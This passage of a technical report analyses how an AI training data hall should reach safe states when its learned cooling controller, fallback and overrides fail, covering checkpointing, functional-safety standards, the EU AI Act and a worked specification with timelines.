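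| Shared storage in the hall | Survives | Usually survives, but out of reach until power returns | Out of reach |
| Storage in another building | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Even a crash without a power failure can make some of the copies in memory unusable. The fastest method in *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) recovers from memory after a software failure, but must reload the last checkpoint from storage after a hardware failure.

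Wan and colleagues justify their number of spare machines by saying that failures in large jobs are typically independent and that several machines very rarely fail at once. This is reasonable for GPU faults. They also put each backup outside the group of machines that the system might remove together. But ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a power failure affecting the whole hall erases every copy held in memory there.

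While the hall is down, drives keep their contents, but a training job can't read them. In Microsoft's West Europe outage, almost 14 hours passed before all the storage units were back. In Sydney, heat damaged some of the storage.

Sending a 1.3-terabyte checkpoint outside the data hall takes under two minutes over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, so a training job could send one every hour and lose at most about an hour of work if the hall burned down. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and matches each kind of storage to a kind of failure, from a GPU crash to an outage of the whole cluster.

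Meta's 100,000-GPU design puts replicas in different buildings, each with a complete copy of the model. If one building lost power, the replicas in the others could in principle continue, but the buildings would need separate power and cooling. Two halls on one chilled-water loop, or two sites that disconnect from the grid at the same voltage dip, may well fail together.

### Saving under a power cap

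A power cap makes the batteries last longer and the hall warm more slowly, but it can slow the saving of a checkpoint. Suppose a cap reduces power to a fraction p of normal and the speed of saving to a fraction s. The batteries last roughly 1/p times as long, and the save takes 1/s times as long. The cap therefore makes the save more likely to finish before the batteries run out only if s is greater than p.

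For example, a 90-second save uses 38% of a four-minute battery. If a cap halves the power, the battery lasts eight minutes, but if the save then takes three times as long, it needs 270 seconds, or 56% of the battery. The save still finishes, but it leaves a smaller share of the battery for shutting down.

A power cap's effect on a checkpoint save depends on which equipment it slows. GPUs do little during a save, so capping them should barely matter once the current step is over. Capping the main processors, the network or the storage servers could matter a lot. If a system like Google's Thunderbolt cut a job to 1% of its processor time, 20 seconds of processor work would take 33 minutes. A checkpoint needs data from every server, so one slow rack can delay the whole save. A designer should therefore cap the GPUs first and exempt whatever the save needs.

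Power caps also lengthen the time between checkpoints if the job schedules them by step count. Meta saves to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. At half speed, the interval would grow to 67 minutes, possibly during a cooling problem, when a failure is more likely than usual. Scheduling checkpoints by time avoids this. Better still, the first temperature alarm could trigger a save before any severe cap takes effect.

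### Incomplete and corrupted checkpoints

If the power fails halfway through a save, some servers will have written their shares and others won't. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) models this by supposing that each of K parts reaches storage with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance of a mixture of old and new parts is

1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K

If a checkpoint has 504 parts and each has a 99.9% chance of being saved, the chance of ending up with a mixture of saved and unsaved parts is about 40%. With many thousands of parts, a mixture is almost certain. This calculation exaggerates the danger in an ordinary save, where a well-designed system waits for every part and retries those that fail. The danger is more realistic when a power failure cuts a save short, although the parts would then be unlikely to fail independently, as the calculation assumes.

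A checkpoint can look normal even if its weights come from one step and its optimizer state from an earlier one. The job could then load both and train badly. The system can guard against this simply by writing a completion marker last and ignoring any checkpoint without one when it restarts the job. It also has to keep the previous checkpoint until the new one has its marker.

Checksums, short values calculated from the data, help detect damage in storage or transit. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model trained across scattered machines, each machine that generates answers compares the checksum of its downloaded weights with a reference value. If they differ, it discards the copy and tries the next checkpoint. But a checksum can't detect an error that was already in the data when the checksum was calculated.

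Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip produces a wrong result without warning. The training job then saves the result as if it were correct. Google estimated that such errors affected the training of its Gemini model every week or two, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting hours to days. The damage may appear much later as a sudden rise in the model's error, or stay hidden in the finished model, as *TrainSDC* (2026) points out.

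Wan and colleagues list temperature changes among the causes of silent corruption. A checkpoint saved while the hall was overheating is therefore less trustworthy than one saved before the overheating began, even if it is complete and its checksum matches.

Keeping only a few checkpoints is risky because errors can go unnoticed for some time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests saving every 5 to 10 minutes and keeping the last three checkpoints, which covers half an hour at most. If an error takes a day to show, all three contain it. A run could instead keep the last three, plus one for each hour of the past day and one for each day of the past month, for a total of 57. At 1.3 terabytes each, they need about 74 terabytes, or about a seventh of the roughly 510 terabytes that Lablup's storage gained in 55 days.

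Catching the error early would be better. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious updates and recalculate the latest step when they find one. This worked in their experiments, but their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in these runs have.

### Testing a restore

The only convincing way to test a checkpoint is to load it and use it. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) proposes running the restored model on a held-out batch of data and comparing its error with the error recorded when the checkpoint was saved. If the two differ too much, the system returns to an earlier checkpoint.

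This test is quick, but it uses only the weights, so it could pass a checkpoint whose optimiser state came from the wrong step. A stricter test would run several more training steps and compare the results with those of the original job. An exact comparison requires the same data to give identical results every time. Meta achieves this in its own hardware tests by switching off some optimisations.

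A restore test should also simulate conditions after a hall-wide failure. Lablup's jobs took 33 minutes on average to load their checkpoints and data, but some of that data was still in the servers' memory from earlier sessions. After a power failure, the memory would be empty and many jobs might be loading at once. Some machines may also be unavailable, so the test should include a restart on fewer GPUs, which WeChat-YATT supports.

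### Work that a checkpoint cannot protect

A checkpoint does not keep a live service available. A company that serves an AI model to users can reload the weights from storage and lose hardly any work, but users' requests fail until it does. Only spare capacity at another site can keep the service running in the meantime.

For some services, going back to a checkpoint would do harm. If CME had restored its markets to their state 19 minutes before the halt, it would have erased trades its customers had already acted on. An exchange or a bank has to record each transaction in a second place before confirming it, so that no confirmed transaction can be lost.

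Restarting from a checkpoint can also repeat actions outside the computer. Reflection AI trained Beam on tasks that included live web searches, which are harmless to repeat, but repeating a payment or an order for parts is not harmless. If an AI agent places an order and then restarts from a checkpoint saved before it, the agent has no record of the order and may place it again. Giving each action a unique number before carrying it out solves this, as long as the receiving system ignores requests whose numbers it has already received.

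A learned cooling controller that restarts from a checkpoint has outdated data about the plant. Staff may have closed a valve by hand or reset a chiller since the checkpoint was saved. The controller should therefore read the actual state of every valve, fan and pump before it takes over from the fallback controller.

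## What standards and law require

Engineers in chemical plants and oil refineries have worked with written rules for safe states since around 2000. The rules are part of functional safety, the field that covers protection that depends on equipment acting correctly. Data-centre designers can use these rules, but hardly anything requires them to. Newer texts address AI directly, but most cover only the fallback controller or a stop button.

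### Safe states in the process industries

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the main part of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511. IEC (2026) lists a 2016 edition, amended in 2017, as current, and Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) describes the differences.

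The 2003 edition defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A note adds that some safe states last only while the process is being controlled. Full cooling in a data hall is one of these, but power off lasts without any control.

The definition contains no limit or duration, but the standard requires a written specification for each safety function (an automatic protective action). The specification must give the safe state, the response time, the arrangements for manual shutdown and a realistic repair time that includes travel. It must also identify states that are safe individually but dangerous together. The standard's example is several relief valves overloading one flare, the burner that disposes of released gas. A data centre has the same problem if every air handler goes to maximum while the site is on generators.

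Process safety time is the formal name for the time budget. According to Primatech, the second edition defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function doesn't act. The safety function has to detect the failure and finish its work within that time. Because the time is measured from the failure rather than the first alarm, in Sydney it started with the voltage dip, almost two hours before the monitoring software reported storage failures.

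### Independence and testing

The safety system has to be separate enough from ordinary control that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. Unless the specification says otherwise, operators also need a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that acts on the equipment without going through the safety system's computer. Amazon's purge mode in Tokyo would not have met that requirement, because the command depended on a PLC. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, written 16 years before the Tokyo incident, describes much the same problem, in which the control system fails and the same cause has already disabled the protection because it uses similar equipment.

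The standard also limits how much protection a designer may claim from ordinary controls. A designer can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and may only claim that an ordinary control layer used as protection reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. Primatech reports that the second edition allows only one such layer if the control system caused the problem. It also reports that a hot backup controller, a spare that runs alongside the main one, doesn't count as independent.

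Suppose a data hall's fallback controller, automatic maximum cooling and purge all belong to its ordinary control system. Under the second edition's rule, the designer could claim a reduction of less than 10 for the three together, not the million that came from multiplying them in the Tokyo example. The hall would therefore overheat at least once in

11 × 10 = 110 years

on paper. For a company with 50 such halls, that is about once every two years. A separate safety function at safety integrity level 2, the second of four grades of reliability, has to reduce the risk by a factor of more than 100.

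These rules also apply to human operators. If the response to a fault in the safety system depends on an operator answering an alarm, the alarm has to be independent of the ordinary control system. The second edition adds that designers should analyse human reliability before claiming that an operator's action reduces risk by a factor of more than 10. Designers could have claimed little risk reduction for the staff on the roof in Sydney.

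Periodic tests, which the standard calls proof tests, look for faults that nobody would otherwise notice until the protection had to work. They must cover the whole chain from the sensor to the valve or motor. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T the time between tests, the chance that a single device fails when needed is roughly

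λT / 2

A purge switch that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years has a 1% chance of failing when needed if staff test it every year, and 5% if they test it every five years. The standard also requires engineers to check what the system does when it loses electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure, and again when the supply returns. Any change to the safety system's program normally requires another full test. Retraining a learned controller would not require one if the controller is outside the safety system.

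Under the 2003 edition, a company that chose a general-purpose programmable controller for a level 2 safety function because of the controller's track record had to show that it used no artificial intelligence.

IEC 61511 comes closest to requiring a response to the loss of every controller. If a safety function has to act continuously and has no backup, a detected fault must trigger a specified action that reaches or keeps a safe state before the hazard develops. But the standard deals with the simultaneous loss of ordinary control, the safety system and the manual stop by making it rare, and doesn't require a further safe state if it happens.

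### Binding or borrowed

IEC publications are "recommendations for international use", according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the definitions for a new edition of IEC 61508. A law, a contract or an insurer can make them compulsory. The consultancy Gofore notes in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) that IEC 61508 is not a harmonised standard under any EU directive, so following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with EU law.

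IEC 61511 lists chemicals, oil, gas, paper and power generation as examples of the industries it covers, and the second edition adds medicines and food. Data centres fit IEC 61508 better, because it applies to any industry and can be used where no specialised standard exists. BSI, the British standards body, has published the draft scope of the new edition of IEC 61508. The draft mainly covers harm to people and the environment, but it allows engineers to use the standard to protect equipment when a failure would be expensive.

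An overheated hall ruins servers and stops services but seldom injures anyone inside, so a hazard analysis that counts only injuries could reasonably conclude that the hall needs no safety function. An operator who applies these standards to a data centre therefore has to add other harms, including lost service and lost work. Lost service can injure people elsewhere, for example if a hospital depends on it, but the operator of a rented hall may not know what its customers run.

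### Run-time assurance and its healthy switch

Functional-safety standards mostly describe protection that stops a process, whereas run-time assurance is meant to keep it running under a simpler controller. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. The module must switch well before the plant reaches its limits, while the simple controller can still keep it within them.

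The illustrative hall from the Sydney example warms by 1.2 °C a minute with no cooling, and its limit is 27 °C. If the fallback controller needs two minutes to restore full cooling and the module checks the temperature every ten seconds, the module has to switch at or below

27 − 1.2 × (2 + 1/6) ≈ 24.4 °C

If the monitor checked only every five minutes, as often as Google's agent acted, the threshold would drop to 18.6 °C. The hall normally runs at 22 °C, so the learned controller could never take over. The monitor therefore has to run much faster than the agent it supervises.

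ASTM F3269, an aviation standard first published in 2017, applies the same idea to aircraft. A safety monitor checks a complex function, and a switch transfers control to a trusted recovery function when the aircraft nears a limit. The standard has no legal force in a data centre. Both designs depend on a working monitor, switch and trusted controller, and on motors or valves that still respond to commands. In Tokyo the fallback had stopped responding, so switching to it would not have helped.

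Some researchers have relaxed that assumption. Stanley Bak and colleagues (2009) moved the trusted controller and the switch onto separate hardware, so that they survive a crash of the main processor or its operating system. In a later design, black-box Simplex, the simple controller does not have to be verified in advance because the decision module checks that controller's planned commands while the system runs, though the module itself must still work.

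Fardin Abdi and colleagues (2018) assumed that all the software could fail or be controlled by an attacker. In their design, a protected timer restarts the whole computer from a clean copy of its software, whether or not anything seems wrong, before the plant can reach a dangerous state. Their examples included a simulated warehouse temperature system, which suits the method because buildings warm slowly. For a hall with a four-minute time budget, a controller that takes 30 seconds to reboot and 90 seconds to restore the cooling would have to begin restarting within two minutes of failing.

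This is the closest run-time assurance comes to surviving the loss of every controller, but the timer, the clean copy and the hardware still have to work. In Tokyo, an automatic reset of the PLCs might have restored cooling sooner, unless a continuing flood of messages locked them up again. A liquid-cooled rack that can last only 30 seconds without cooling would need a much faster recovery method.

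### Guidance on AI in industrial control

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned cooling controller belongs in the second group if a conventional safety function exists. The report offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*.

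Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary from the German standards body DIN, covers the same three uses and says that engineers should apply TS 22440 together with existing functional-safety standards. The specification therefore seems likely to treat a total loss of control as those standards do. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

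The new edition of IEC 61508 will refer to TS 22440. In the draft scope, BSI says the standard covers class I AI software, and class II AI software with the extra requirements in TS 22440. Roughly, engineers can assess class I with existing methods, while class II needs additional ones. For class III, which has no adequate methods, the draft extends the integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. IEC's 2026 project record shows that voting closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027.

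Agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published more practical advice in December 2025. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers computers that control physical equipment, including building management systems. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and add the AI's failure states to their existing safety procedures. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which would weaken the human override when it is needed.

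This guidance is voluntary, and most of it assumes that the non-AI system works. CISA recommends keeping a "known good state", but mainly so that staff know when to repair a system or restore it from a backup. That state could be just a sound copy of the software, which doesn't specify valve positions. CISA notes that each sector has its own safety states and procedures for equipment, but data centres have no agreed set.

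CISA also mentions that some modern PLCs run small learned models, including for maintaining a known safe state. In such a plant, the AI runs on the device that is supposed to protect against it, so falling back on the PLC, as is usually advised, no longer offers much independence.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The halt applies to the AI system, so the natural way for a cooling agent to comply is to hand the plant to the fallback controller. The article doesn't require a further safe state in case the fallback has also failed.

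Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in their surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A backup plan is therefore optional if the provider can show resilience in another way. A regulator could argue that a common-cause failure is a fault in the surroundings, but the article doesn't specify a response to one.

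It is doubtful that either article applies to a cooling agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers data-centre services. A recital, which guides interpretation, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. It gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example.

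An agent that only saves energy has no protective function, so on this reading it would probably fall outside the list. But the Act's 2024 definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, so a cooling agent that could ruin a hall full of servers might qualify. A learned system that decides when to shut down an overheating hall is a much clearer case of a safety component.

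None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). According to Cooley, the Omnibus also clarified parts of the Act's scope, so an operator should check the definition of a safety component in the amended text.

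| Text | Force in a data centre | Response to failure | Covers the loss of every controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them | A defined safe state, a separate safety function and regular tests | Partly; they make it rare |
| Simplex and ASTM F3269 | None | A switch to a trusted controller | No; some later research does in part |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Conventional safety functions around the AI | Only as far as the IEC standards do |
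| CISA's principles | Voluntary | A return to non-AI control, and a plan to bypass the AI | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems only, from December 2027 | A way to stop the AI in a safe state | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems only, from December 2027 | Resilience, possibly through a backup plan | No |

### Should a rule choose the safe state?

The outages are some evidence for binding rules, because Amazon and Microsoft fixed the weak points in Tokyo and Sydney only after customers had lost service. Customers can hardly press an operator to fix such faults beforehand, because they can't see what a PLC does when it loses its network. One site's protection can also harm its neighbours, which is why regulators are making grid rules for data centres mandatory.

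But a rule that specified the safe state would often specify the wrong one. Maximum cooling wetted the servers at Prineville, and an open valve feeds a leak. Rules also become outdated. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before any of the learned controllers described above. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a broader objection to the AI Act in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this. The objection has less force for cooling agents, because the Act may not apply to most of them.

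A better rule would let the operator choose the safe state but require them to document the state, its limit and its duration, and to test it with every controller disabled. IEC 61511 already works largely this way for individual safety functions. The tests would cost money and carry some risk in a live hall, so it would make sense to start with large sites and accept tests on one hall at a time.

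An operator could comply with little effort by declaring that every hall switches off. The declaration would still be useful to customers if the operator had to tell them, because they would know to keep a second copy of their work elsewhere.

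## A worked specification for one data hall

Suppose an operator has a 1 MW hall that trains AI models, with a learned controller choosing the cooling settings. The operator has to write down and test what happens if that controller, its fallback and the human override all fail. The hall is imaginary, and its numbers are assumptions unless a source is named. The assumptions include the valve positions, trigger temperatures and test intervals, which a real operator would have to work out for the site's own equipment.

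| Item | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Computers | 90 training servers at 10 kW each, plus 100 kW of storage and network equipment |
| Cooling | Ten air handlers and two chillers, 1.25 MW in total |
| Heat capacity | 50 MJ per °C |
| Air entering the servers | 25 °C at the start, with a limit of 40 °C |
| Regular checkpoints | Every 20 minutes, to storage in another building |
| Extra checkpoint | 20 seconds to finish a training step, then 60 seconds to write |

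The hall starts warm. Operators typically keep the supply air below 25 °C in halls packed with GPUs, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026). The limit is 40 °C, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) gives as the reliability threshold for one common class of server. The paper also mentions a machine with a safety threshold of 45 °C. A short period just under the limit does little harm. Servers fail 1.61 times as often at 37.5 °C as at 20 °C, so an hour at 37.5 °C adds about as much risk as 1.6 hours at 20 °C.

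With no cooling, the heat balance from the Sydney example gives a warming rate of 1.2 °C a minute and a time budget of

(40 − 25) / 1.2 = 12.5 minutes

This estimate is probably generous. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder write in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, that a hall could easily warm by 5 °C a minute or more at first. Because the air heats up first, the average temperature in their simulation of a small 400 kW room rose by 6.3 °C in the first minute and by only 2.6 °C over the next four. If the imaginary hall also warmed by 6.3 °C in the first minute and then by 1.2 °C a minute, it would reach its limit in about eight minutes.

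The 50 MJ also includes the chilled water, which absorbs heat from the hall only while the pumps circulate it. If the water accounts for 20 MJ and the pumps stop, the hall warms by 2 °C a minute and has 7.5 minutes.

A liquid-cooled hall would need a different specification. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates the heat capacity of an eight-GPU server, including its cold plates and coolant, at 12,000 joules per degree. Without coolant flow, such a server drawing 10 kW would warm by 15 degrees in 18 seconds. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports a similar result for computers in space, where a 5 kW unit uses up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. It concludes that the hardware must cut the power within seconds, because moving the work elsewhere takes too long to protect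 the chips.

### Three safe states

The specification relies on a cooling monitor, a small device with its own sensors and no connection to the building's control network. It sends a pulse every five seconds while the fans are moving air and cold water is flowing. The pulse stops if either the cooling or the monitor fails.

| | Maximum cooling | Half power, with a checkpoint | Power off |
|---|---|---|---|
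| Trigger | 30 seconds without a signal from an air handler's PLC, or air at 28 °C | 30 seconds without a monitor pulse, or air at 28 °C | Training servers: air at 30 °C, or 10 minutes without a pulse. All computers: air at 35 °C |
| Energy source | Grid or generators, plus a separate ten-minute UPS for fans and pumps | The computers' normal supply and UPS | None once the breakers are open |
| Transition time | 30 seconds for the fans, up to 12 minutes if the chillers have stopped | 30 seconds for the cap, 80 for the checkpoint | 2 minutes for an orderly shutdown, 20 seconds for the breakers |
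| Parts shared with the failed layers | Motors, pipes and power panels | None for the cap; possibly network switches for the checkpoint | Breakers that operators also use |
| What is lost | Electricity and water | Half the training speed | Service, and any unsaved work |
| Maximum duration | 16 hours, set by the water tank | About 24 minutes without cooling | No limit |
| Exit condition | Every PLC has restarted and passed its readiness check | Air at or below 25 °C for 15 minutes | Air at or below 25 °C, and cooling proven at full output |
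| Who authorises the exit | Facilities manager on duty | Facilities manager and head of computing | Facilities manager and head of computing |
| Test | Freeze one PLC every three months, and all of them once a year | Silence the monitor for one row every month; restore a checkpoint every three months | Heat the thermostats and open the breakers once a year |

Maximum cooling comes first because it uses only electricity and water and may end the emergency. It also needs more working equipment than anything else in the table, so the other steps shouldn't wait for it to fail. The checkpoint starts as soon as the cooling is in doubt, while the servers, network and storage are still cool. Cutting the power comes last because it interrupts any save in progress and ends any chance of the cooling recovering. It depends on the fewest parts, so the operator can leave it until late, as long as the breakers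 open before the hall reaches 40 °C.

If the chillers have stopped, maximum cooling barely fits the time budget. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the chillers take 12 minutes to restart, which would leave this hall 30 seconds to spare. The power cap gives the chillers time to restart.

When the hall is running on generators, the cap has to come before maximum cooling, because the extra fan power could overload the supply. After Hurricane Sandy cut the power in Lower Manhattan in 2012, the operator zColo ran on generators for three days before they began to falter. It shut down parts of its cooling to reduce the load, and thermal runaway soon followed, according to Engineered Systems. Switching off computers would have reduced both the electrical load and the heat.

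Two people authorise the return to full power, one from facilities and one from computing, because facilities staff know the state of the cooling and computing staff know how much power the servers will draw. Davis and Bizo warn that liquid cooling blurs the boundary between these teams, so the specification should name people and their deputies instead of departments.

The exit conditions must also allow for the heat stored in the hall. Lin and colleagues point out that a hall whose cooling only just matches its load can never return to its original temperature. This hall has 0.25 MW of spare cooling at full load, so it cools by 0.3 °C a minute and takes 33 minutes to get from 35 °C to 25 °C. At half load it takes 11 minutes. Staff should therefore keep the cap on until the hall is back at 25 °C.

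### What each machine does without a command

| Equipment | Position without a command | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Air-handler fans | Full speed | A relay that connects the motor directly to its supply |
| Chilled-water valves | Fully open | A spring |
| Chilled-water and condenser pumps | Full speed | A preset in the motor drive |
| Chillers | Running, with water at 10 °C | The chiller's built-in controls |
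| Cooling-tower fans | Full speed, or off below 2 °C outdoors | A mechanical thermostat |
| Tower top-up valve | Opens as the water level falls | A float |
| Valve on a leaking air handler | Closed | A leak sensor wired to the valve |

The fans' relay bypasses the motor drive as well as the PLC, because the drive contains a small computer. The pumps in this hall still depend on their drives, which stay off the network because network traffic stopped the pump drives at Browns Ferry.

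Full fan speed is of little use without water. According to Lin and colleagues, if coolers run on a UPS but their pumps don't, the coolers will blow hot air into the cold aisle. The fans and pumps in this hall therefore share a UPS. It is separate from the computers' UPS because motors can interfere with computing equipment on the same supply.

Valves should close for a leak but open for overheating, so the two hazards need different triggers. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) found that the temperature inside a server enclosure hardly changes when a leak starts, and recommends using coolant pressure and humidity for rapid detection. If those readings close the valve on one air handler, the other nine can still remove 1.125 MW, which is enough. False alarms on several air handlers at once could cut off the hall's cooling, so the wiring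 lets only one valve close automatically. Any further leak alarm starts an orderly shutdown of the training servers instead.

### Deciding that a controller is unhealthy

A safe state depends on the check that triggers it. Two failures at Microsoft, a day apart in late September 2026, show opposite mistakes in such checks. Both involved ordinary cloud software, not cooling or a learned controller, and Azure published a detailed review of each.

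On 29 September, requests to Azure's AI services in central Sweden failed intermittently for almost six hours:

1. An update to one service cleared its caches, the local copies of data that it used often.
2. The service then had to request the data again, and traffic to a second service rose to about 20 times its normal level.
3. The running copies, or instances, of the second service used up their network connections and couldn't reach their database.
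4. An automatic health check tested whether each instance could connect to that database. The instances failed the check and restarted.
5. With fewer instances running, the rest had more work, so more of them failed and restarted.

The database itself was healthy. Adding instances and computing power didn't solve the problem. At 15:40 UTC engineers changed the health check so it no longer needed a remote connection, and service was back 18 minutes later.

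On 30 September, an update restarted gateways that link customers' own networks to Azure. These gateways run in redundant pairs. Azure's software marked the restarted gateway as healthy before it had recovered its configuration and routes, so the update restarted its partner too, leaving some customers with no working gateway. After failing for about 30 minutes to fetch their configuration, the gateways applied the last known good settings, stored locally, and the connections returned.

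In Sweden, the check tested something outside the instance, so a network problem made it restart software that would otherwise have kept running. The gateway check tested too little. Either mistake could happen in a data hall. A PLC that restarts whenever it loses its connection to the building's database would let a database fault disrupt cooling. A PLC that reports a healthy status before it has read its sensors could let a software update continue from one air handler to the next until none was cooling.

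Falling back on stored settings is a good idea, but waiting 30 minutes is too long for this hall, which reaches its limit in 12.5 minutes without a cap and 24 minutes with one. The PLCs here wait 30 seconds. The stored settings must also be ones that engineers have tested at full load, not simply the learned controller's most recent ones.

The specification therefore has separate checks for separate decisions:

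| Question | Evidence | Response if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the controller running? | A counter that its own control loop advances | Restart it, at most twice in ten minutes, then leave it off |
| Is it ready to take over? | Fresh readings from all ten air handlers, and the real position of every valve | Leave the present controller in charge |
| Is the cooling working? | Air flow, water flow and water temperature from the monitor's own sensors | Start the safe-state sequence |

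The limit on restarts prevents a loop like the one in Sweden. Only one PLC may restart at a time, so a faulty check can't disable more than a tenth of the cooling. If several PLCs fail the same check within a minute, none of them restarts and the relays switch the fans to full speed, because the check itself or something the PLCs share is more likely to be the cause than several separate breakdowns.

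A learned controller can also be wrong while it is running and ready. Luo and colleagues found that their model's predictions often did not depend on the proposed actions, yet still scored well on historical data, in which most actions hardly varied. To catch this, they used the model to predict how energy use would change if a chiller setpoint moved by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the result with what engineers expected. Their model was retrained every day, so a specification for a similar agent should require such a test before each new version takes control.

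The agent's own uncertainty can provide another warning. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, separates ordinary randomness, such as fluctuating demand, from conditions unlike the training data. Only the unfamiliar conditions trigger a handover to a conservative controller. Zhang tested this on simulated power networks, but it would also suit a cooling agent, since training workloads vary widely even on a normal day. However, the agent's own networks calculate the uncertainty, so a fault in them could hide the problem. High uncertainty is a good reason to remove the agent from control, but the agent should also be removed if the monitor stops sending pulses, even when the reported uncertainty is low.

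### From 25 °C to power off

Suppose every controller fails at once and all the cooling stops with them. In the worst case that the specification has to cover, maximum cooling doesn't start either. The power cap takes effect after one minute, when the hall has reached 26.2 °C, and halves the warming rate. The time to the limit becomes

1 + (40 − 26.2) / 0.6 = 24 minutes

The full sequence ends well before then:

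| Minutes and seconds | Event | Air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The controllers and the cooling stop | 25.0 °C |
| 0:30 | Silence triggers maximum cooling, which fails, and an extra checkpoint | 25.6 °C |
| 1:00 | The cap cuts the computers to 500 kW | 26.2 °C |
| 1:50 | The checkpoint is complete | 26.7 °C |
| 7:20 | The training servers begin an orderly shutdown | 30.0 °C |
| 9:20 | The training servers are off, and 100 kW of storage and network equipment remains | 31.2 °C |
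| 41:00 | Thermostats cut the power to everything | 35.0 °C |

The cap slows only the GPUs, so it doesn't delay the checkpoint. The orderly shutdown, which includes another save, takes two minutes because the last training step runs at about half speed.

Once the training servers are off, the hall warms by 0.12 °C a minute, which gives staff more than half an hour to restore some cooling while the stored data remains available. Without the orderly shutdown, the hall would reach 35 °C at 15:40, and everything would lose power at once.

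The 30 °C trigger is a compromise. It would shut down the training servers before chillers that need 12 minutes to restart came back. Raising the trigger to 33 °C would delay the shutdown to 12 minutes 20 seconds, just long enough for the chillers to restart. But if the cap failed, the hall would warm by another 2.4 °C during the two-minute shutdown and pass 35 °C, so the thermostats would cut the power before the servers had finished saving. An operator with faster chillers could avoid this trade-off.

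The cut-off breakers have to sit between the UPS and the servers, or the servers would keep running on batteries. The breakers open one row at a time, two seconds apart, because a sudden drop in GPU load is the worst case for many power designs, according to *AI Load Dynamics* (2025). Ten rows take about 20 seconds, during which the hall warms by at most another 0.4 °C.

### Removing one assumption at a time

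The sequence depends on accurate temperature readings, a working cap and a successful save. The table shows what happens if any one of these is missing.

| What goes wrong | Training servers off | Air temperature then | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cooling | 9:20 | 31.2 °C | Almost none |
| Temperature sensors stuck at 25 °C | 10:00 | 31.6 °C | About 8 minutes, at half speed |
| The cap does not engage | 6:10 | 32.4 °C | Almost none |
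| Every extra save fails | 9:20 | 31.2 °C | Up to about 27 minutes |

**False sensor readings.** If the electronic sensors are stuck at 25 °C, the 28 °C and 30 °C triggers never act. The silent monitor still starts the cap and the checkpoint, and after ten minutes it cuts power to the training rows without warning. Ten minutes is short enough even if the cap has also failed, because the hall would be at 37 °C by then. The 35 °C cut-off would normally act before that. It uses mechanical thermostats, which don't share the electronic sensors' wiring or software.

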